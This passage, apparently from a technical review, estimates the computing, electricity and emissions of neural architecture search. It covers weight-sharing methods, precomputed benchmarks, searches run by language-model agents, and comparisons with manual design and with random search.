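Both methods choose a design by its performance with weights it shares with other designs, although the finished network will have its own weights. The usual measure of how much this matters is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of designs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. A tau of 0.6 means that the shared-weight ranking puts 80 per cent of pairs in the right order, if there are no ties.

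Early tests of weight sharing were discouraging. *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020) found that the shared-weight ranking matched the true ranking only loosely and changed from one training run to the next. The candidate ranked first was actually between 15th and 19th. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) traced part of the problem to how researchers tested candidates. Most image networks rescale their internal numbers using averages collected during training, and averages collected over many candidates do not suit any one of them. Recalculating the averages for each candidate about tripled the correlation between the two rankings.

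Another weakness of DARTS is that it trains a network that mixes candidate operations but delivers one without the mixture. *SCARLET-NAS* (2019) describes a large discrepancy between the two networks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suffer from it.

*Rankitect* (2023) compared weight sharing with separate but shortened training in an industrial test at Meta. Weight sharing ranked candidates better when each received little data, because its weights were already partly trained, but separate training overtook it at about 200 million training examples. Weight sharing reached a tau of roughly 0.6, while separate training on 3 billion examples reached about 0.8, or 90 per cent of pairs in the right order. Meta's researchers chose separate training. For a company that will run the winning network at a very large scale, a better ranking can matter more than a search that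 uses less computing.

### Training one network for many devices

An app may need a different network for each model of phone, and most methods repeat the search or the training for every one. Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, instead trained a single large network containing about 2 × 10¹⁹ smaller ones that work without further training. They trained the largest network first and gradually introduced versions with smaller filters, fewer layers and narrower layers, so the smaller networks started from weights that the large one had learned. Without this gradual order, the smaller networks interfered with one another, and one of them reached only 71.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet instead of 74.8.

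The training took about 1,200 GPU-hours on V100s. Testing 16,000 of the smaller networks, at about nine seconds each, took another 40 GPU-hours and produced data for a program that predicts accuracy, with a typical error of 0.21 percentage points. A search for a new phone uses these predictions and a table of the phone's speeds, so it needs almost no further computing. The total is about 1,240 GPU-hours, or 52 GPU-days, for any number of devices.

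Once-for-All largely avoids the ranking problem because the phone runs the shared weights themselves, so a candidate is as accurate on the phone as it was inside the large network.

How much computing Once-for-All saves depends on the number of devices. ProxylessNAS, another method in the comparison by Cai and colleagues, takes 200 GPU-hours to search and 300 to train for each device, so it uses less computing than Once-for-All for one or two devices and more for three or more. For the 40 devices assumed in their main comparison, Once-for-All uses 16 times less computing than ProxylessNAS and about 1,300 times less than MnasNet, a reinforcement-learning search that takes 40,000 GPU-hours per device.

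### Predicting accuracy with little or no training

A performance predictor is a program that learns from a sample of trained candidates to estimate the accuracy of the others. It avoids most of the training, but the sample must be trained first, so a predictor is worth using only when the search considers many more designs than the sample contains. Pham and colleagues list Progressive NAS, a 2017 search that used a predictor, at 150 GPU-days, while Liu and colleagues list it at 225. Both figures are about a tenth of the GPU-days that NASNet used.

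*How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (2021) compared 31 ways of estimating accuracy, including weight sharing and shortened training, by preparation time, time per candidate and rank correlation (Kendall's tau). The time allowed per candidate ranged from one second to five hours, and five hours was enough to almost complete training. Only seven methods offered a combination of speed and reliability that no other method beat. Weight sharing was quick, but its tau values were not high.

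The methods that need the least computing do not train the candidates at all. The program gives a candidate random weights, passes a batch of data through it and calculates a score from its response, for example from how much the response differs between images. *Trainless Model Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2021) credits Joe Mellor and colleagues with the first search that worked entirely without training. Such scores can also speed up other methods. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) reports that they cut search time by more than 56 per cent on one benchmark, with slightly better final accuracy.

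Researchers are still looking for better scores. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) presents one that takes about two seconds to compute for each design. It also finds that two older scores, SynFlow and JacCor, rank designs poorly because most of their values bunch together. *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns* (2026) and *InTrain* (2026) propose others.

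Scoring 20,000 designs, the number trained in the NASNet search, would take about 11 hours on one GPU at two seconds each. ENAS took about as long in 2018, although on a different chip. When a search needs this little computing, training the chosen network usually takes more computing than finding it.

### Looking up precomputed results

To compare search methods fairly, researchers must run each one many times, which multiplies the computing required. Precomputed benchmarks, such as Dong and Yang's, avoid this.

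The first widely used neural architecture search benchmark, NAS-Bench-101, appeared in 2019. It contains 423,624 designs for CIFAR-10, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) explains that the creators limited each cell to three operations and nine connections to keep the number of designs manageable. They trained each design three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 passes over the data), for a total of just over 5 million training runs.

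Building it may have taken about 55,000 GPU-days, more than twice the highest estimate for Zoph and Le's search. *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* gives about 0.7 GPU-hours for training one design. If that figure is for the longest run, the three long runs per design come to about 37,000 GPU-days across all designs, and the shorter runs account for the rest.

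NAS-Bench-201, the smaller benchmark by Dong and Yang, covers CIFAR-10 and two other sets of images, which take about 1.4 and 4 GPU-hours per design to train on. Training every design once on each of the three sets takes roughly 4,000 GPU-days. Much of this training was duplicated, because only 6,466 of the designs are really different. Two descriptions can produce the same network when a connection is deleted or passes data through unchanged. Dong and Yang trained the duplicates anyway, partly because rounding errors can make identical networks give different results.

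A search that trains 1,000 candidates uses about a sixteenth of the energy needed to train every design in NAS-Bench-201 once, so the benchmark saves as much energy as it used after replacing about 16 such searches on the same images. NAS-Bench-101 would have to replace nearly 1,900. Studies now run far more trials than that. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* averaged results over 100 trials for each of 154 combinations of time limits. Not all of these trials count as savings, since nobody would have run so many without stored results.

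The stored results can also mislead. In *NAS-Bench-Suite*, Mehta, White and colleagues (2022) tested popular methods on 25 combinations of search space and dataset, and found that many conclusions from a few benchmarks did not hold on the others. Later benchmarks therefore cover a wider range, and *Neural Architecture Search as Multiobjective Optimization Benchmarks* (2022) lists some for language, speech and the speed of different hardware. For search spaces with too many designs to train them all, NAS-Bench-301 uses a model to predict the results of untrained designs.

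Looking up results can also hide how much computing a method would need in practice. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022), a collection of precomputed training-free scores, makes experiments at least a thousand times faster, and it recommends that researchers add back the time it would have taken to calculate each score.

### The reported costs

The table shows how much computing one search takes with each method. For DARTS, the figure covers the four runs that the method uses. The figures come from the original papers, except those for the first search and Progressive NAS, which come from later papers. The last row is a calculation for 20,000 designs.

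| Method | Year | Chip | GPU-days | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search | 2016 | K40 | 11,200–22,400 | Tuning and final training of the best design |
| NASNet | 2017 | P100 | 2,000 | Other searches; training on ImageNet; possibly full training of the best 250 |
| Progressive NAS | 2017 | Not listed | 150–225 | Final training |
| AmoebaNet | 2018 | K40 | 3,150 | 14 other full searches; 13 tuning set-ups; full training of the best 20 |
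| ENAS (cells) | 2018 | GTX 1080 Ti | 0.45 | Final training |
| DARTS | 2018 | GTX 1080 Ti | 4 | Choosing among the four results (1); final training on CIFAR-10 (1.5) and ImageNet (12) |
| Once-for-All | 2019 | V100 | 52 | Optional extra training for each device |
| Weighted response correlation | 2025 | Not listed | 0.5 | Final training |

To convert GPU-days into emissions, suppose that every GPU uses 300 watts, including its share of the server. Suppose also a PUE of 1.58 and the American average of 0.429 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. One GPU-day then comes to:

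$$24 \text{ h} \times 300 \text{ W} \times 1.58 \div 1000 = 11.4 \text{ kWh}$$

$$11.4 \text{ kWh} \times 0.429 \text{ kg per kWh} = 4.9 \text{ kg of CO}_2\text{e}$$

The following results are calculations on these assumptions, not measurements:

| Work | GPU-days | kWh | CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet, one search | 3,150 | 35,800 | 15 tonnes |
| AmoebaNet, all 15 searches in the comparison | 47,250 | 538,000 | 231 tonnes |
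| DARTS, four runs | 4 | 46 | 20 kg |
| DARTS, with selection and both final trainings | 18.5 | 210 | 90 kg |

Real and colleagues ran 15 searches to compare evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, five with each method. On these assumptions, the 15 searches together emitted about four-fifths of the 284 tonnes that Strubell and colleagues wrongly calculated for the Evolved Transformer search. The power draw of the K40s is a guess, and the real figure was probably lower because Google's data centres were more efficient than average. Still, a research project on architecture search could plausibly emit hundreds of tonnes.

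### Why GPU-days do not compare

The AmoebaNet search, which used evolution, appears to have taken over 50 per cent more GPU time than the NASNet search, which used reinforcement learning. The totals are not a fair comparison of the two methods, because the AmoebaNet search ran on K40s, which are slower than the P100s used for NASNet, and trained slightly larger candidates for 25 passes instead of 20. When Real and colleagues ran both methods on the same hardware with 20,000 candidates each, the methods reached similar accuracy, and evolution was ahead in the early stages.

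Estimates of emissions have the same problem. Cai and colleagues use a rate of about 0.28 pounds of CO2e per GPU-hour for almost every method in their comparison, whatever chip it ran on. That is nearly the same as the rate Strubell and colleagues calculated for a P100, which was too low. Cai and colleagues' rate gives 154 kilograms of CO2e for Once-for-All, compared with about 250 under the assumptions above.

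Published totals vary even for a single search. Zoph and colleagues mention 500 GPUs in the main text of the NASNet paper and 450 in the appendix. Pham and colleagues give 450 GPUs for three to four days, or 1,350 to 1,800 GPU-days. *SNAS* (2018) lists 1,800 GPU-days, and Liu and colleagues list 2,000.

Papers also differ in how many searches their figures include. The 4 GPU-days for DARTS cover four runs, while the 0.45 for ENAS covers one. Liu and colleagues, who developed DARTS, chose the best result from its four runs. When they did the same with eight runs of ENAS, the total computing time rose to 4 GPU-days and the error rate barely changed. The NASNet figure covers one search, although the three published NASNet designs came from the best three searches.

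Whether a figure includes final training matters most for methods whose search takes little computing. Finding a cell with DARTS takes 4 GPU-days, but training the resulting network on ImageNet takes another 12. The 52 GPU-days for Once-for-All already include training on ImageNet, so the total is about 3 times that of DARTS, rather than 13 times.

None of these figures includes the human work of designing the search space. Zoph and colleagues took their 13 operations from hand-designed networks, fixed the overall layout by hand and ran preliminary experiments to find a suitable space. AmoebaNet used the same space, and ENAS and DARTS searched for similar cells with fewer operations. ENAS and DARTS therefore needed little computing partly because of what people had already learned from hand-designed networks and from earlier searches that used much more.

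## What does a search run by language-model agents cost?

In the searches described so far, people decided which designs the program could consider. A language-model agent can make many of those decisions itself, because it writes the code for each network. It still has to train the candidates, which takes most of the computing. The searches below range from 9 GPU-hours for a small task to about 20,000 GPU-hours for a long research project.

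These figures exclude the electricity the language model uses. Developers usually report it in dollars or tokens, or not at all. A rough estimate for two searches puts it at about 1 per cent of the electricity used to train the candidates, but the share can be much larger when candidates train quickly.

### How an agent searches

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor and a job scheduler, and work through many steps without a new instruction for each. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) put a single agent in charge of designing an image classifier. At each step, the agent reads a log of its earlier experiments, proposes one change and writes down its reason. It then edits the code, submits a training job and stops until the job ends. If the new network beats the best one so far, the agent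 keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code.

A conventional search can only combine operations that people have listed in advance, whereas an agent can write new ones. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, used a language model to design spiking networks, whose units send on-or-off pulses instead of continuous values. In one of the best designs, the network's pulse activity controls how it updates its memory. None of the seven published search spaces the researchers checked could express this mechanism without an extension.

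Most of an agent's ideas still come from people. In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave their system, ASI-Arch, a library drawn from about 100 papers. They then had a language model classify the origin of each part of the resulting designs, and it traced 52 per cent to the library, 38 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments and 10 per cent to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, original ideas accounted for 6.6 per cent.

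This freedom makes weight sharing difficult, because the shared network would have to contain candidates that the agent has not yet written. Agents therefore usually train each candidate separately, as in the early searches, and use proxy tasks to reduce computation.

### AgentNAS

AgentNAS, the system in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, combines an agent with a conventional search. In the first phase, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, with training settings for each. The program trains each network for 30 per cent of the intended length, up to an hour of GPU time. The model then reviews the ranking, summarises what worked and proposes more networks. After at most 160 candidates, the program fully trains the best eight and keeps one.

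In the second phase, the language model turns this network into a search space. It marks as many as 20 parts as replaceable and writes up to eight alternatives for each. The third phase searches the combinations without the language model, using the evolutionary method that produced AmoebaNet, and tests at most another 160 candidates.

The developers tested AgentNAS on 17 tasks, using a machine with eight RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. On 11 of the tasks, it beat the published results they compared it with. The network from the first phase had already beaten those results on 10 tasks.

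The language model improved its designs quickly and then stalled. The developers tested whether switching methods helped by letting the model continue for up to 480 candidates and comparing the results with a conventional search that started where the model stopped improving. For several combinations of task and model, switching produced a better network for the same number of candidates.

Conventional search did not help on every task, however. When the developers repeated six of the tasks ten times each, the third phase brought a statistically significant improvement on three, while the average test result became slightly worse on the other three. The largest gain in the main results, on a task called Spherical, also shrank. One run had reduced the error rate from 45.1 to 38.7 per cent, but the average over ten runs fell only from 47.4 to 45.2 per cent.

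All 17 searches together took about 4,600 GPU-hours, of which the third phase used 55 per cent. The table shows four of the tasks and the average:

| Task | GPU-hours | GPU rental | Language-model charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NinaPro (hand gestures) | 9 | $1.95 | $9.69 |
| Chesseract (chess results) | 105 | $44.78 | $33.69 |
| Satellite (satellite data) | 148 | $14.93 | $4.77 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 698 | $92.81 | $8.97 |
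| Average of all 17 | 271 | $45.16 | $12.96 |

The charge for the language model depends mainly on the length of the code it reads and writes, and hardly at all on the size of the network. The chess task had the highest charge because its code is long, although its networks have only about two million weights. The satellite networks have up to 67 million weights, but their code is short and that task had the lowest charge.

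A weight-sharing search needs much less GPU time than AgentNAS. On the ten tasks for which the developers list both, the weight-sharing method GAEA took 317 GPU-hours in total and AgentNAS took about 3,400. GAEA ran on V100s, so the difference in actual computing is smaller than the difference in GPU-hours. AgentNAS found the better network on nine of the ten tasks.

### Longer searches

Zhao and colleagues' search for spiking networks took 3,171 GPU-hours on V100s. In each of ten rounds, the language model generated 1,080 usable designs, and a performance predictor helped choose at most 16 for training. The search trained 151 designs, at about 21 GPU-hours each. Training all 10,800 would have taken about 227,000 GPU-hours. The 3,171 GPU-hours exclude running the language model, training the 20 networks the search started from, and the final training of the best designs.

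Safdar and Saadeldin's agent worked for ten weeks and used about 2,400 GPU-hours on a mixture of chips. One early change produced roughly 80 per cent of the total improvement on CIFAR-10, and the agent later ran dozens of experiments with little progress. It recovered after the researchers gave it access to published papers, although they changed other things at the same time. They attribute much of its caution to a rule that discards any change that does not immediately improve the network.

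ASI-Arch used far more computing. It trained 1,773 small networks in about 10,000 GPU-hours, and testing the promising ones at larger sizes brought the total to about 20,000. Xu and colleagues report that the search did not stall, because the number of designs that beat existing ones kept rising almost in proportion to the number of experiments. That count is limited evidence, since it can keep rising even if the best design barely improves, but the average scores of their top 50 designs also continued to improve.

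The next table converts these totals into emissions, again assuming 300 watts per GPU, a PUE of 1.58 and the average American grid.

| Search | Networks trained | GPU-hours | kWh | CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNAS, average task | About 265 | 271 | 129 | 55 kg |
| Single agent, ten weeks | About 130 | 2,400 | 1,140 | 490 kg |
| Spiking networks | 151 | 3,171 | 1,500 | 650 kg |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773, plus larger versions | 20,000 | 9,500 | 4.1 tonnes |

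Newer chips can use several times as much power as this, so the figure for ASI-Arch may be too low. Its emissions were still probably closer to the corrected estimate of 3.2 tonnes for the Evolved Transformer search than to the original estimate of 284 tonnes.

The number of candidates is a poor guide to how much computing a search needs. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 agents that ran for 80 rounds, with at most one new network in each. These networks had 150 million weights and trained on about 15 billion tokens, while ASI-Arch's small networks had 20 million weights and trained on one billion. At six operations per weight per token, each of the team's networks needed about 110 times as much arithmetic. If all 80 rounds led to training, the search used about five times as much arithmetic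 as ASI-Arch's 1,773 small experiments.

### GPU time that agents waste

Agents do not always use their GPUs well. Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ComputeWise*, using nine research tasks and a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs at their original speed. They knew in advance the right answer to each task and the experiments needed to reach it. Across 148 runs with eight language models, 52 per cent of the GPU time went to work the answer required, 22 per cent went to unnecessary work, and the GPUs were idle for the remaining 26 per cent.

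In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose among nine optimizers (rules for adjusting a network's weights). Eight could be ruled out within half an hour of training, but the agent completed all 50 available training runs. This took 19 hours, compared with 4 hours for a careful schedule. Its GPUs were busy 93 per cent of the time, so GPU utilization, the usual measure of efficiency, would not have shown the problem.

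When the researchers simply told two of the models to keep every GPU busy, unnecessary work rose from 21 to 26 per cent of GPU time. They got better results by having the agent first write a plan stating which early results would make other experiments unnecessary, and then having an ordinary program start and stop the jobs. Across five models, this removed over 80 per cent of the extra time taken compared with a careful schedule.

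These percentages probably overstate the waste in typical research, because Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents had wasted time even after simple fixes. The tasks also offered a fixed list of experiments, while an agent designing networks invents its own as it goes. Wasted time also doesn't translate directly into wasted electricity, because an idle GPU uses less power than a busy one.

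AgentNAS shows signs of the same problem. Its 17 searches occupied the eight-GPU machine for 1,183 hours, or about 9,500 GPU-hours, but the developers recorded only about 4,600 hours of GPU time. If that record is complete, the GPUs were idle about half the time.

### The language model's own electricity

Researchers can measure the power of their own GPUs, but the language model usually runs on another company's servers, so they see only the token count and the bill. *AgenticPruner* (2026), which uses a language model to help shrink trained networks, is typical. Its resource table lists 195 GPU-hours, 136.8 kilowatt-hours and 54.7 kilograms of CO2 for the GPUs. The table lists 323 calls, about 661,000 tokens and a charge of $3.69 for the language model, but not its energy use.

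The larger searches also don't report how much computing the language model used. Zhao and colleagues report a bill of about $170 for the language model but exclude its computing from their GPU-hours. Safdar and Saadeldin's table of computing lists jobs and GPU-hours but not tokens. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which run on servers the researchers don't control, so its 20,000 GPU-hours cannot include the computing for those models.

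Converting tokens into energy is difficult because some take much more computing than others. An agent sends the model its whole history again at every step. To avoid processing the same text each time, the provider stores intermediate results in a cache. In the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analysed, tokens read from the cache made up 94.75 per cent of the total and newly written ones 0.36 per cent. Treating every token as new would greatly overstate the energy used, but reading the cache also uses energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates that caching cuts the energy for processing the input of a typical coding request by a factor of 13.6. The energy for reading the stored results remains 13 times as high as in an ordinary chatbot request.

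One way round this is to start from the bill. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the electricity behind his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by applying a figure for each kind of token to his records. Hunner (2026) gives the result as about 1,300 watt-hours a day, and Willison (2026) puts the same use at $15 to $20 a day in tokens. That is 65 to 87 watt-hours per dollar. At 75 watt-hours per dollar, the language models used roughly this much electricity:

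| Search | Charge | Language model (kWh) | Training (kWh) | Model's use relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNAS, average task | $12.96 | 1.0 | 129 | 0.8% |
| AgentNAS, NinaPro | $9.69 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 17% |
| Spiking networks | $170 | 13 | 1,500 | 0.8% |

The estimate assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of electricity regardless of the model and mix of tokens, which is certainly not true. Couch also built on another estimate, from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, that a typical question uses about 0.3 watt-hours.

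One measurement suggests that the estimate of 1 kilowatt-hour could be too high. In tests cited by *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), the open language model Llama-3 70B used 0.39 joules for each token it wrote. At that rate, writing the 430,000 tokens of an average AgentNAS task would take about 0.05 kilowatt-hours. But this leaves out the two million tokens the model read and all equipment except the GPUs, and Claude may need more energy per token. Even if the true figure were ten times the estimate, the language model would have used less than a tenth as much electricity as training on the average task, though more than training on NinaPro.

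Price alone is a misleading guide to electricity use. The language model accounted for 22 per cent of the AgentNAS bill but probably only about 1 per cent of the electricity, because old graphics cards are very cheap to rent. The developers paid about 8 cents per GPU-hour, while Pakhomov and colleagues price an H100, a more recent Nvidia chip, at $6.88.

The language model's share also depends on how the agent works. Zhao and colleagues adapted ASI-Arch to their own problem, and its nine cooperating agents cost about $440 to run while training only 39 networks, or about $11 per network. Their own method cost about $1 per network. If the original ASI-Arch's agents also cost $11 for each of its 1,773 small networks, they would have cost about $20,000 in total, and its language models would have used around 1,500 kilowatt-hours, about a sixth as much energy as training. This estimate is very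 uncertain, partly because the original used different language models.

More expensive models could raise the tokens' share of the cost further. Pakhomov and colleagues write that an agent's tokens cost almost nothing compared with its GPUs. In their example of the nine optimizers, the tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. But when they ran their improved method with GPT-6 Astra, typical token charges ranged from $18 to $183 per run, depending on the task. The highest charge would pay for about 27 hours on an H100, and the experiments needed for their nine tasks take between 6 and 53 hours.

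## Does automated search use more energy than manual design?

Researchers do not seem to have run a fair test, which would give a team of people and a search program the same task and chips, then compare the electricity each used to reach the same accuracy. Existing records show that people designing by hand also train thousands of networks, and that a manual project can use more computing than a large search. But most searches choose among designs that people have largely worked out already, so the energy they use usually adds to the energy used in manual design instead of replacing it.

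The two are hard to compare, mainly because data on manual design is missing. Papers about automated search normally give the number of candidates or the GPU time, because the search is their subject, while papers about hand-designed networks describe the finished design and perhaps a few variations, but not the failed experiments. Comparing the published figures therefore means comparing a whole search with a single training run.

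### One hand-built model

Strubell and colleagues are an early exception. In the paper that contained the disputed search estimate, they also examined the logs of every training job used to develop LISA, a model that Strubell and others published in 2018. LISA labels the grammar of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom.

| Work counted | Training jobs | GPU-hours | CO2e |
|---|---|---|---|
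| Training the model once | 1 | 120 | 39 lb (18 kg) |
| Tuning it for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | about 940 lb (430 kg) |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | 78,468 lb (35.6 tonnes) |

The middle emissions figure is calculated at the same rate per GPU-hour. The project used about 58 GPUs continuously for 172 days. Some jobs crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days. The whole project used 2,000 times as much computing as training the finished model once.

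Even this work was partly automated. The jobs belonged to 123 small grid searches, in which a program trains a model with every combination of a few listed settings. People looked at the results and chose the next grid. Architecture search differs mostly in how many decisions the program makes before a person steps in.

The corrected estimate for the Evolved Transformer search is 33,544 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, assuming ordinary hardware in an average American data centre. By the same accounting, the manual project emitted 2.3 times as much.

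The 33,544 pounds attributed to the search are less than half of LISA's total, but they cover only the main search, while LISA's total includes failed and preliminary jobs. So and colleagues had run 18 trial searches beforehand. Including those could bring their total to about 140 tonnes on the same hardware, four times as much as LISA.

The two projects also differed in hardware and task. LISA's developers used Titan X and M40 cards, which are older than the P100s assumed for the search and did less computation per GPU-hour. LISA was built to analyse sentences, while the search was for a translation model. Both projects started from the Transformer, so neither total includes the experiments behind that design. With only one project of each kind, there is no way to tell how much of the difference between the totals comes from the design method.

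### The experiments behind Olmo 3

A much larger record covers Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 7 or 32 billion weights, and each size has an ordinary version and a "Think" version that reasons at length before answering. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the computing used for the final training runs and the development work before them.

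They measured the power of each GPU more than once a second. To include the rest of the servers and the network, they multiplied by 1.74, an estimate from Epoch AI. They then multiplied by the Texas data centre's PUE of 1.2 and by the local carbon intensity of 0.332 kilograms per kilowatt-hour.

The total was 8.34 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. The final runs took 1.49 million of these, and the other 6.85 million, or 82.2 per cent, went to development. The share varied by stage:

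| Stage | What the model learns from | GPU-hours | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of words of general text | 4,074,000 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | Smaller, more carefully selected data | 2,481,000 | 97.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 300,000 | 92.9% |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts at problems | 1,413,000 | 91.8% |
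| All stages | | 8,335,000 | 82.2% |

Pretraining has the lowest share because its final runs are so long. The final runs for preference optimization are short, but the developers tried many versions before settling on one.

Development emitted 2,757 tonnes, and the final runs emitted 647. Generating artificial training data on a supercomputer added 675 tonnes, and the share of emissions from making the hardware added 172, for a total of 4,251 tonnes. Development alone emitted almost ten times the 284 tonnes once attributed to the Evolved Transformer search.

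Very little of this may have been architecture design, however. Morrison and colleagues describe development as tuning, failed runs and experiments with data mixtures, reward rules and other choices. Any architecture experiments would probably fall under pretraining, where development took 2.8 million GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues do not list them separately. Olmo 3 is good evidence that trial and error by people uses far more energy than the final run, but it does not show how much energy it takes to design an architecture by hand.

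An earlier account from 2025, also led by Morrison, found that development used roughly 50 per cent of the computing for a series of models with up to 13 billion weights. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages in modern training, each of which needs its own experiments. This can explain only part of the rise, because the earlier account concentrated on pretraining, and development made up 68.5 per cent of the computing for Olmo 3's pretraining alone.

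### Spending at AI companies

Financial data suggest that commercial developers also spend most of their research computing on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, compared three companies:

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
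| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from documents they published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of operations in each, the likely efficiency of the chips and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. These estimates have wide margins of error. The estimate for Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's final-run spending, ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

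These figures are shares of spending. Denain and Wu point out that GPUs tend to do less work per hour during experiments, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so development's share of operations is probably smaller than its share of spending. Morrison and colleagues cite the same caveat but conclude that it would make the gap larger, which seems to be a mistake.

The caveat may not matter much for energy, since development of Olmo 3 took 82.2 per cent of the GPU-hours and a similar share, 80.9 per cent, of the GPUs' energy. A bigger problem for this comparison is that the companies' research budgets also cover basic research, synthetic data and unreleased models. Most of that spending, like most of the Olmo 3 total, went to things other than choosing an architecture.

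### Comparing searches with chance

If people use so much computing on trial and error, a program that chose better experiments could save a lot of energy. The simplest way to test whether search programs choose well is to compare them with random choice.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends comparing search methods with two baselines, random sampling and random search. Random sampling picks one design from the search space without testing any, so the search uses no computing and the expected result is the average of all designs in the space. Random search tests many random designs and keeps the best, so it can use as much computing as any other method.

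Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random sampling on five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they ran eight searches, drew eight random designs from the same search space, and trained all the resulting designs in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched designs were on average less accurate than the random ones. Only PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where the developers had tuned most of the methods, the largest gain in accuracy was about 0.7 percentage points. All eight methods need less than 4 GPU-days, so the result does not cover the early searches that trained every candidate separately.

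The gains were small partly because the designs being searched differed little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space, and their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent, with an average of 97.03. Retraining the same design from a different random starting point changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, which was enough to change much of the ranking. The training recipe mattered far more, as longer training, wider layers and various ways of altering the images raised accuracy by more than 3 points without any search.

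Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran each method ten times and got similar results. On CIFAR-10, random designs averaged 96.48 per cent accuracy, DARTS 96.62, ENAS 96.76 and NAO, which uses a performance predictor, 96.86. BayesNAS averaged 95.99, below the random designs. At predicting text from the Penn Treebank collection, random designs beat both DARTS and NAO on average.

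They conclude that none of DARTS, ENAS and NAO significantly outperforms random sampling. That is a little too strong, since their own statistical tests on CIFAR-10 show a significant lead for ENAS and NAO, though it is less than half a percentage point.

### Random search with the same computing

A random sample of designs is a weak baseline because it involves no testing. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing as DARTS and tried two ways of making it efficient. One was early stopping, in which every design trains briefly and only the best quarter continues to the next round, with four times as much training. The other was weight sharing, as in ENAS, but with designs chosen at random instead of by a controller.

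| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, repeated by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 55.5 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |

Lower is better in both columns. Each method used about 9 or 10 GPU-days for CIFAR-10 and at most 2 for the language task. The small differences between the methods are not very reliable. When Li and Talwalkar repeated random search with weight sharing on the language task, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 56.5, worse than the DARTS result. Six runs on CIFAR-10 gave errors from 2.85 to 3.00 per cent.

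Earlier papers had made automated search look better by comparing it with random search that tried very few designs. According to Li and Talwalkar, ENAS was compared with a single random design and DARTS with 24 on CIFAR-10. With early stopping, random search evaluated more than 700 designs in 9 GPU-days.

Hand-designed networks did better still. The best one in the comparison reached a perplexity of 54.4 on the language task, and another reached an error of 2.31 per cent on CIFAR-10. But the CIFAR-10 network had about six times as many weights as the one from random search, so it would use more energy to train and run.

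Li and Talwalkar suggest measuring a search method by how much more computing random search would need to match it. This is more useful for comparing energy use than a difference in accuracy. The results from Yang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this measure for DARTS. Its networks beat the average random design on CIFAR-10 by about 0.3 percentage points, and the standard deviation of random designs was 0.23. If accuracy follows a normal distribution, about one random design in 11 would match the DARTS networks.

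A random search that fully trains 11 designs, at 1.5 GPU-days each, would take about 16 GPU-days. One run of DARTS takes 1 GPU-day, plus 1.5 to train the result, which is roughly a sixth as much computing, though its gain in accuracy is tiny. But random search with weight sharing did about as well as DARTS with about the same computing. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from using less computing to evaluate each candidate, with little due to how the candidates are chosen.

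### Where search does better

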